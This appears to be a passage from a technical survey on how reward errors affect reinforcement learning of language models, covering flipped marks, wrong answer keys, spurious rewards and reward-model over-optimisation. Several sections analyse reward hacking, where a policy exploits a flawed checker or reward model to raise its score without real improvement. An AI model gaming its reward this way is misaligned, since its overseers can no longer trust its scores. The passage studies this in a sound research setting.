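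The collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than the theory predicts. For a prompt with a 12.8% success rate, the equation predicts a decline about one fifteenth as fast as the improvement from correct marks. But the model lost 12.6 points in the time that training with correct marks took to add 8. Rad and colleagues suggest that longer answers could explain part of the difference. Their software gives zero reward to answers that exceed the length limit, and a model may write longer answers as it deteriorates. These zero rewards would add false negatives and push J further below zero, so the error rates in this run may have changed during training.

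### The effect of a KL penalty

The prediction that the outcome is unchanged also assumes no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, random flips lower the final accuracy even when their rates are constant. If training uses the rewards without standardising them, shrinking the reward gap from 1 to J has the same effect on the best policy as raising the KL coefficient from β to β/J. The best policy then multiplies the reference policy's odds of a right answer by e^(J/β), instead of by e^(1/β) as it would with correct marks.

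Suppose the reference policy is right 1% of the time and β is 0.2. The best policy is then right 60% of the time with correct marks, but only 25% of the time with J = 0.7. More training would not close this gap. The loss can be negligible if the penalty is weak. At β = 0.05, both policies are right more than 99.9% of the time. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random flips strictly lower the end point of GRPO with a KL penalty, and Rad and colleagues also find an equilibrium that depends on J.

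El Mansouri and colleagues also trained five small models with Dr. GRPO at the error rates used above, 0.1 and 0.2. On the same mathematics benchmark, final accuracy was 1.8 points lower for Llama-3.2-3B and 12.8 points lower for Qwen3-4B than after training on correct marks, and the other three models fell in between. J was 0.7 for all five, so J alone does not determine the size of the loss. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping of the probability ratio, so some of the loss could be a delay in learning and some could come from the set-up.

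### Errors that differ between prompts and answers

A checker's J can be positive on average but negative on some prompts. In the earlier example, the answer key lists 12 when the right answer is 14. The false-negative rate on that prompt is 1, so J = −ρ₊, which is negative whenever the policy sometimes answers 12. Training on that prompt alone would teach the wrong answer. Training on a large dataset may still improve the policy, because what it learns from other prompts carries over. Researchers disagree about how much real annotation errors hurt.

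The theory also depends heavily on the assumption that the checker accepts all wrong answers to a prompt at the same rate. Suppose instead that the checker always accepts the right answer and one wrong answer, X, and always rejects the rest. If a policy gives the right answer with probability 0.2, X with probability 0.3, and other wrong answers with probability 0.5, the checker's false-positive rate is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and J is 0.625. The theory for random flips would therefore predict steady progress towards 100% accuracy.

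The right answer and X both receive a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.5. Under the logit rule from the first example, each logit rises in proportion to the answer's probability, so X gains faster. The right answer starts with 40% of the probability on accepted answers, and its share can only fall. Accuracy rises at first as the rejected answers disappear, but it can never exceed 40% and later declines. Meanwhile, the average training reward rises towards 1.

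In this example, the checker's error rate changes even though its rules stay the same. As the other wrong answers disappear, X makes up nearly all the wrong answers that remain, so the false-positive rate approaches 1 and J approaches 0. A developer who measured J only at the start would miss this decline.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of failure in the experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly and introduce errors of their choice. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random flips slowed learning but left final accuracy about the same, as Rad and colleagues predict.

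The result changed when the checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly all of the models' wrong answers, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with a perfect checker. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors, so that the checker accepted only errors that were too high, or only those that were too low. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, and so had a higher J, but it led to worse final accuracy, especially for OLMo3-7B.

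Error rates can also change because the policy becomes more capable. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker that judges answers without a reference solution rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Its false-positive rate was therefore 0.32 for the weak models and 0.83 for the strong ones. At the higher rate, J is positive only if the checker rejects fewer than 17% of right answers. The study compared different models rather than following one through training. Gupta and Joshi regard a similar decline in checkers with reference answers as a hypothesis. If J changes over time, the equation of Rad and colleagues still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but a positive J at the start no longer guarantees a good outcome.

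Persistent errors do not always cause visible harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python tasks, once with the usual few tests per task and once with a different set of about a hundred. The smaller test sets accept the same wrong programs every time, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. After 400 steps, however, the model trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks than the model trained on the larger sets. The 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

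Unlike in the decimal experiments, the policy did not learn to produce more of the accepted mistakes. Their share of the rewards stayed about the same throughout training. This may be partly because the mistakes varied. In the largest group of false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different. Inspection also showed that only about half of the rewarded false positives were really wrong programs, which limits the damage they could do. Zhang claims this result only for small models and short training.

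## Experiments on training with wrong rewards

In experiments on real models in 2025, two teams reported large gains in mathematics from random rewards, deliberately wrong labels, and rewards with 40% of the marks flipped. In 2026, a third team rechecked the supposedly wrong labels, found that many were right, and concluded that truly wrong labels do serious damage. The teams put different kinds of error into the rewards, so their measurements conflict less than their conclusions do.

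### Random rewards and incorrect labels

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO. They varied only the rule that decides which answers get a reward of 1. The table gives the gain in accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, after 300 training steps.

| An answer gets a reward of 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
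| it matches the correct key | 29.1 |
| it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 |
| it matches a label chosen because it is wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts something in the box for the final result | 13.8 |

To make the wrong labels, Shao and colleagues took the model's most common answer to each training problem and kept the problems where that answer was wrong. They then rewarded answers that matched it. For the coin-toss rewards, they also tried reward probabilities of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.7, which gave similar gains at different speeds. A probability of 0 changed nothing, as expected.

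The gains were smaller on newer problems. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, correct labels raised accuracy by 15.3 points, while coin tosses and wrong labels each raised it by 10.2. On the 2025 edition, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended, correct labels did clearly better than the other rules, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

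Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. Both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every rule except the coin toss, including the rule that rewarded wrong labels. The two OLMo2 models gained significantly only from correct labels, and the Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong.

### Where the random-reward gains come from

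A coin-toss reward has J = 0, so something in the training other than the reward must explain the 21.4-point gain. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which GRPO shares with PPO.

The clipping rule from the first section shows how this can happen. Random rewards push each token's probability up and down equally often. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.1 and ε is 0.2. Above 0.12, clipping blocks further upward pushes but not downward ones. Below 0.08 it does the reverse, so the two effects roughly cancel. For a token that starts at 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit of 0.72 applies, so clipping can block only downward pushes. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write, provided that training takes several gradient steps per batch.

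One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is reasoning in Python code without running it. Before training, 65% of its answers on MATH-500 did this, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of such answers to about 90% or more. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added only about 8 points, so the switch to code cannot explain the whole gain in accuracy. Shao and colleagues also raised the share directly, by prompting for code and by rewarding it, and accuracy rose significantly in both cases.

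The low starting score may account for some of the gain. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% without training. That is nearly as much as the coin tosses added, although the team says its training results hold across several prompts. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu chose *Spurious Rewards* as the first case in a comparison of published scores with official or standardised ones. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few solved examples, since adding those examples requires no training.

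Another possibility is that the model had seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In that study, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model could not have seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) combines the two ideas and proposes that random or wrong rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

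Memorised problems cannot explain every case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. According to Gupta and Joshi, it also finds that the clipping effect is too small to act as a learning signal. The paper finds that clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, but that reducing variety alone did not improve accuracy.

The newest evidence also weakens the claim that the effect is specific to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on prompts that contained random tokens in place of a problem. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and put the final answer on a marked line, held-out accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after 500 steps. Training on the random tokens alone gave a very different result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed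 the same pattern. OLMo-2 must already have had most of the ability needed to reach 68.5%, because neither the rewards nor the random tokens contained any mathematics. Some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format.

Given results like these, a rise in benchmark accuracy is weak evidence that a reward is any good. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test a new method on several model families and compare it with training on random or wrong rewards.

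### Training with 40% of the marks flipped

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, used a reward that still carried some information. They trained the general-purpose Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems, sampling four answers per problem, and flipped the rewards at rates from 0% to 50%. When they flipped a problem's rewards, all its right answers got 0 and all its wrong ones got 1.

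Accuracy on MATH-500 started at about 5%. It peaked at 75.85% with correct marks and at 72.02% with the marks flipped on 40% of problems. Training failed when 50% were flipped, where J is zero. Comparing peaks makes the noisier runs look somewhat better than they were, because a score that fluctuates more has a higher peak for the same average.

The flipped marks also taught the model less than the climb from 5% to 72% suggests. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored correctness and rewarded 40 phrases that often appear in good solutions, such as "We know that". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model reasoned for so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. Most of the climb evidently did not require checking answers. Training with correct marks reached a peak 5.6 points higher than the phrase reward did, while training with 40% of marks flipped peaked only 1.8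 points higher, about a third of that gain. With 40% flips J is 0.2, so the theory predicts a weak but positive effect.

Lv and colleagues found less tolerance for wrong rewards in open-ended tasks. They trained policies with reward models of 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy, and GPT-4o compared the policies on 200 prompts. The policy trained with the 85%-accurate model had a net win rate only 4% above that of the policy trained with the 75%-accurate model, but 25% above that of the policy trained with the 65%-accurate model. Accuracy may not be the only cause, since the least accurate model also gave scores much closer together, which leaves less difference between good and bad answers for the policy to learn from.

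Robustness also depends on the policy. Llama-3.1-8B learned less than the Qwen models even with correct rewards, and it tolerated noise poorly. Gupta and Joshi note that it collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4 and the noise should only have slowed its learning.

Lv and colleagues chose to flip whole problems because they expected flips of individual answers to do little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the code-training study mentioned earlier, found the opposite, according to Gupta and Joshi. Flipping all the marks in up to 15% of groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run's, while flipping 10% of individual marks lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

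Group baselines probably explain this. Flipping all the marks in a group of wrong answers leaves their rewards equal, so the group still contributes no gradient, but flipping only one mark reinforces that wrong answer. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that a lone rewarded answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, compared with 1 for each rewarded answer in an evenly split group. Lv and colleagues used a value model instead of a group baseline, so this difference would not have appeared in their runs.

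### Labels that are really wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used. In a first sample of 20, they found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several right answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise that two forms of an answer were equivalent.

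To clean the data, they asked GPT-5 Pro for every right answer to each problem and compared the labels with its list, first with a symbolic checker and then with GPT-5 as a judge. They removed the 16.4% of labels that matched, leaving 12,769 problems. A manual check of 100 of the judge's final decisions found no errors, which puts its error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The first sample still suggests that 16.4% is a low estimate, because if that were the true share of correct labels, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more only about 1% of the time.

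Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on correct labels, on the cleaned set of wrong labels, and with a format reward for putting an answer in a box. The model trained on wrong labels scored lower than the one trained on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. It did no better than the model trained with the format reward, and on some benchmarks it scored up to 5.6 points lower.

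On average across the benchmarks, training on wrong labels raised the model's solve rate with one attempt per problem but lowered it by up to 6.1 percentage points with several attempts. The model's answers also became shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME, compared with 1,343 after training on correct labels.

The two teams' results for wrong labels are closer than Zhu and Kang suggest by calling the earlier findings "invalid". Shao and colleagues measured a gap of 5.0 points between correct and wrong labels on MATH-500, and Zhu and Kang measured 9.0. The correct labels left in the original data could explain the difference, but the two gaps come from different training set-ups, and Zhu and Kang give no result for the uncleaned labels in their own. The interpretation needs more correction than the numbers. A model can score higher after training on wrong labels, but if rewarding a mere formality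 works as well, the model has learned nothing useful about mathematics from those labels.

A further run used random labels, such as an integer between 1 and 1,000, as the answer key to each problem. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model, and Zhu and Kang stopped the run early because it was collapsing. This is consistent with the coin-toss result, because a fair coin rewards about half of all answers, right or wrong, while a random label almost never matches an answer. With 64 problems per step and 16 answers to each, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a match means that about one of the 1,024 answers gets a reward. If it is the only rewarded answer in its group of 16, its advantage is 3.87, so one wrong answer that happens to match could dominate the update. This may explain the collapse, although Zhu and Kang did not test it.

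The mathematics runs also take only one gradient step per batch, where clipping has almost no effect, so they do not test whether clipping explains the gains from coin-toss rewards.

Zhu and Kang next mixed correct and wrong labels. Averaged over the benchmarks, the cost rose from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. At 50%, they tried five alternatives to plain GRPO:

- Dr. GRPO, the variant described earlier.
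- TIS, which corrects for differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them.
- DAPO, which skips groups with identical rewards and loosens the upper clipping limit.
- SAPO, which adapts the clipping to the advantage.
- PGFC, a correction for known error rates, to which they gave the true rates.

None of the five beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels.

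### Why a wrong key differs from a flipped mark

Zhu and Kang object that Lv and colleagues drew their errors at random, while most real checkers are deterministic. Gupta and Joshi likewise trace the disagreement to the kind of error. We can calculate the difference for a single problem.

Suppose the answer key for a problem lists a wrong answer as correct, and the policy gives the right answer with probability p and the keyed answer with probability w. The checker accepts only the keyed answer, so the false-positive rate is w/(1 − p) and, as in the earlier answer-key example, J is minus that rate. If p is 0.3 and w is 0.4, J is −0.57. The average reward is 0.4, so the advantage is +0.6 for the keyed answer and −0.4 for the right answer. Under the logit rule from the first section, the keyed answer's logit rises by 0.24 and the right answer's falls by 0.12. If the policy never gives the keyed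 answer, every reward is 0 and the problem has no effect on training.

If the answer key is correct but each mark independently has a 40% chance of being flipped, J is 0.2 on every problem. The right answer then has a small advantage in reward, which accumulates over repeated visits to the problem. If the key itself is wrong, repeated visits reinforce the same mistake.

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole problems, so J was either 1 or −1 on any one visit, with an average of 0.2. They trained for 150 steps of 128 problems each, which covered at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems, so few problems could have come up twice. The model had little chance to average out errors on any one problem, so it must have learned from what different problems have in common.

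A simple calculation shows how such shared learning responds to the two kinds of error. Suppose that a habit such as checking one's algebra makes right answers likelier on every problem, and that p and w are the same throughout. A correct key pushes the right answer's logit up by p(1 − p), a wrong key pushes it down by pw, and a flipped problem pushes it down by p(1 − p). If a share f of the problems is faulty, the average push is

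p[(1 − f)(1 − p) − fw] with wrong keys, and p(1 − p)(1 − 2f) with flipped problems.

| Type of error, with p = 0.3 | Average push at f = 0.4 | Share of faulty problems at which the push reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped problems | 0.042 | 50% |
| Wrong keys, w = 0.4 | 0.078 | 64% |
| Wrong keys, w = 0.05 | 0.120 | 93% |

With no errors, the push would be 0.21. On a single visit, a wrong key does less harm than a flip because it rewards one wrong answer instead of all of them. The extra danger of a wrong key comes from repeating the same error across visits, and it is greatest when the key matches a mistake the policy often makes.

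The labels in Zhu and Kang's data were mistakes of this kind. During training, the average reward on wrong labels was 149% higher than on correct ones, so the model matched its own old errors much more easily than it produced the right answers. With 100% wrong labels, accuracy peaked at about step 200 and then declined. At 64 problems per step, the model had by then seen every problem once and was starting to see them again. The timing fits the repetition account, but Zhu and Kang did not vary the number of repeats, so it could be a coincidence.

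At moderate error rates, two studies measured similar drops in accuracy. On MATH-500, Lv and colleagues' model dropped 3.8 points when rewards were flipped on 40% of problems, and models trained with Zhu and Kang's alternative algorithms dropped just over 3 points or more with 50% wrong labels. Both teams describe a policy that still learns but ends up a few points worse. The comparison is rough because the models and algorithms differ.

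### Human errors, and models other than Qwen

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. Zhu and Kang's mathematics runs are limited in the same way, since they all start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their last experiment covers more models and uses human errors instead of artificial ones.

The task was Text2SQL, in which a model turns a question into a database query and gets a reward of 1 if its query returns the same result as a human-written reference query does. Zhu and Kang drew 600 training items at random from BIRD, a widely used dataset. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them. They corrected 372 of the items, which gives the 62% error rate cited earlier.

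They then trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters (two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.3-70B) on the original and corrected versions. On a separately corrected test set, the models trained on corrected data scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher. This is the best evidence that wrong labels matter outside Qwen and mathematics, though each model saw the same 600 items ten times, so repetition was likely to hurt.

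The share of faulty references does not show how many items had a negative J. A faulty reference query can still return the right result on a particular database, so the reward is correct. Another may return a result that no model ever produces, which removes the item from training without teaching a mistake. Training is likely to reward a wrong query only when the reference reflects a plausible misreading of the question.

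Zhu and Kang also tried PGFC on this data, with the error rate set to the measured 62%. It did not consistently improve on plain GRPO and was significantly worse on GPT-OSS-120B. Models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected data. A single error rate does not identify which references are wrong, and in these experiments only correcting the references recovered the lost accuracy.

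## Which reward errors do the most harm

A reward model's score can be too high or too low by any amount, whereas a right-or-wrong mark can be wrong in only two ways: a wrong answer marked right or a right answer marked wrong. The harm from a reward model's errors therefore depends on which answers it misscores, by how much, and how often the policy produces them.

### Over-optimisation

Training on a proxy reward favours good answers, but it also favours answers whose scores are too high, and the scores alone don't distinguish them. Suppose the true rewards of a policy's answers to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With 16 answers, the chosen answer's score is on average 2.50 above the mean, but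 only 1.25 of that is true reward and the rest is error. Choosing by true reward would have gained 1.77 on average.

For independent normal rewards and errors, an answer with score r has an expected true reward of

E[r* | r] = μ + (r − μ) · Var(r*) / (Var(r*) + Var(e)),

where μ is the mean score. The errors average zero over all answers but not over the answers that selection keeps.

Policy-gradient training selects answers in a similar way, but gradually. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5 and β is 0.1, that answer's probability relative to correctly scored answers is exp(5), or about 148, times what it should be.

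In the normal example, stronger selection keeps raising the true reward, though only half as fast as the score. With real reward models, the true reward often rises at first and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

### Measurements with a synthetic gold reward

Measuring the decline precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold reward, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, with either best-of-n sampling or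 PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

Two simple curves fitted the results. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold reward was

R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for PPO.

The constant a describes the early gain and b the later loss. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). Halving b therefore doubles the maximum gain and moves the peak to four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). It also predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula works less well near the start of training because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

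Larger reward models had smaller values of b. In the PPO runs, a was nearly the same for every size, so a small reward model was about as useful as a large one early on, but further optimization against it began to lower the gold reward sooner. More comparisons also helped, although reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

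Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy reached their peak gold rewards at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. They had expected larger policies to exploit a reward model faster. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

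The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold reward at that divergence. It therefore affected the gold reward the same way as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They attribute the loss of gold reward mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that length is always good, and a policy trained on its scores will keep writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

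The gold reward was a language model's score, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between annotators' choices and what people want. The proxies also came from the same GPT-3 family as the gold model, so their errors may have been unusually similar to its own.

### What later experiments changed

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in win rates, as judged by GPT-4, for methods that fit the policy directly to preference comparisons. The PPO formula fits those win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d (the square root of the KL divergence), fits about as well, so the data don't show that the two kinds of training need different curves. Correcting for answer length did not prevent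 the decline.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The comparisons cover at most 2M answers, where M is the number of comparisons, and the data say nothing about any other answer. The best of N normal draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Limiting the KL divergence to K imposes a similar ceiling, so the gain in true reward cannot exceed

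σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log M) plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, a curve in √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line explained 57.1%. The results rule out rapid growth with more data but barely distinguish the two slow-growing curves. The pattern also held when the annotator model's random choices reversed 33.6% of the labels.

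Aouad and colleagues ran these tests with best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the best policy under a KL penalty; they did not train a policy. Their formula also gives only an upper bound and does not explain why the true reward falls. If a reward model gave every unfamiliar answer an average score, a larger KL budget would neither help nor hurt. The observed declines suggest that reward models give some unfamiliar answers very high scores.

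### When a KL penalty cannot contain the error

A KL penalty depends on how rare an answer was under the reference policy, and takes no account of how wrong its score is. Suppose a policy moves a share α of its probability onto a set of answers that the reference policy gives with probability q, and leaves the relative probabilities within and outside the set unchanged. The divergence is

KL = α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − q)).

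If we rank the answers by how much the reward model overrates them and move 1% of the probability onto the top millionth (α = 0.01, q = 0.000001), the KL divergence from the original distribution is only about 0.08 nats. How much this shift raises the average error depends on the distribution of errors.

Suppose the errors follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and minimum 1, where the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x². The top millionth of errors are all above 1,000 and average 2,000, so giving the answers with these errors 1% of the time raises the mean error by about 20. If the errors are standard normal instead, the top millionth average only 4.95, and the same change raises the mean error by about 0.05.

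| Change to the policy | KL cost | Rise in mean error, Pareto | Rise in mean error, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1% onto the top millionth | 0.08 nats | 20 | 0.05 |
| Move 0.001% onto the top trillionth | 0.00015 nats | 20 | 0.00007 |

In the Pareto case, using rarer answers produces the same rise in mean error with less than 1/500 of the KL divergence. The required divergence can be made arbitrarily small, because even rarer answers have even larger errors. With normal errors, the most efficient change is to shift the whole distribution slightly. A shift of m requires m²/2 nats, so 0.08 nats can raise the mean error by at most about 0.4.

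*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reward has a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean under the reference policy, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The mean of a light-tailed quantity can change only slightly when the divergence is small. If the true reward is light-tailed and the errors give the proxy a heavy tail, a policy can therefore have an enormous proxy reward and a true reward barely different from the reference policy's.

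This result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward, but it shows only that such policies exist. Training might never reach them. If a policy gives an answer once in a million samples, that answer will rarely appear during training, and training can't reinforce it until it does. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training, in which case the true reward might grow too.

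They also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy's true reward grow without bound if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, the true reward has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution. Selecting only answers above a score threshold gives a similar contrast under slightly stronger assumptions. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected answers grows without limit if independent errors have light enough tails, but returns to the overall average if the errors are heavy-tailed.

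### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling model. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal in two of the three tests. The third test, Starling on random tokens, gave ambiguous results, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a policy's answers.

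They then used an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. Giving the best sequence it found 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. The divergence would be large even at 1% because the sequence was so improbable under Llama.

This is some evidence against extreme heavy tails. However, 16,000 texts are too few to show much about the top millionth, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. The tests also measured the scores, not the errors. The true reward and the error could both have heavy tails that cancel in their sum, but Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 avoids the problem because its errors are bounded.

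If reward models are light-tailed, the declines that Gao and colleagues measured need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on the quality of the answer. Suppose, for example, that true rewards are standard normal. The reward model adds a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2 to answers whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and scores all other answers correctly. The score is unbiased at every level of quality and has a light tail. But the highest scores come almost entirely from middling answers with large errors, so the average true reward can't keep rising past 1, however strict the selection becomes.

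### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy poorly, because the policy gradient depends on how far apart the scores are, while accuracy measures only their order.

Take the earlier prompt where the policy gives the wrong answer A with probability 0.7 and the right answer B with probability 0.3. A reward model that scores them 0 and 0.01 has perfect accuracy. But the push on B's logit is 0.0021, a hundredth of its value with rewards of 0 and 1. Under the same logit rule, and with a learning rate of 1, the expected proxy reward rises at the rate

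Σ π(y)² A(y)² ≤ Σ π(y) A(y)² = Var(r).

The variance of the scores among the policy's own answers, called the reward variance, limits how fast the policy can learn. It differs from the variance of the gradient estimate, which baselines reduce.

A higher learning rate would fix the problem if all the gaps between scores were equally small. It helps less if the reward model assigns clearly different scores to answers the policy never gives but nearly equal scores to the ones it does give. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation within each group, as GRPO does, can enlarge those small gaps, but it enlarges any errors in them by the same factor.

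*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for language models. The training time needed to raise the expected true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If V is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the gradient starts small and the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

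For any initial policy, there is provably a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model scores one very good answer far above all the others and can rank the rest in the wrong order. The proof assumes that each answer has its own logit and that training uses exact gradients. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't guarantee fast training, but accurate reward models are not generally slower.

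Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, using the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. A sixth proxy ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but had much smaller gaps between most scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale. The table shows three of the trained proxies, the sixth proxy and ArmoRM.

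| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate proxy with small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
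| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate proxy with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first two epochs, one of the trained proxies raised it faster than training directly on ArmoRM did. This advantage disappeared with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and in some cases fell.

After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's answers had a correlation of −0.28, and an average of reward variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. Judging by the coefficients, these correlations cover only the six proxies. One of the six was built to be accurate and slow, which helps explain the negative correlation, and Razin and colleagues say accuracy would not always correlate negatively with the gain.

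A reward model needs accuracy as well as high variance. In a second experiment with four public reward models, one had the highest variance for every policy tested and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but those gains didn't carry over to the true reward because its accuracy was low. The best of the four differed between policies, since a reward model can separate one policy's usual answers well and another's poorly. This difference between policies may also help explain why some of the highest-scoring reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiments barely helped.

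### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

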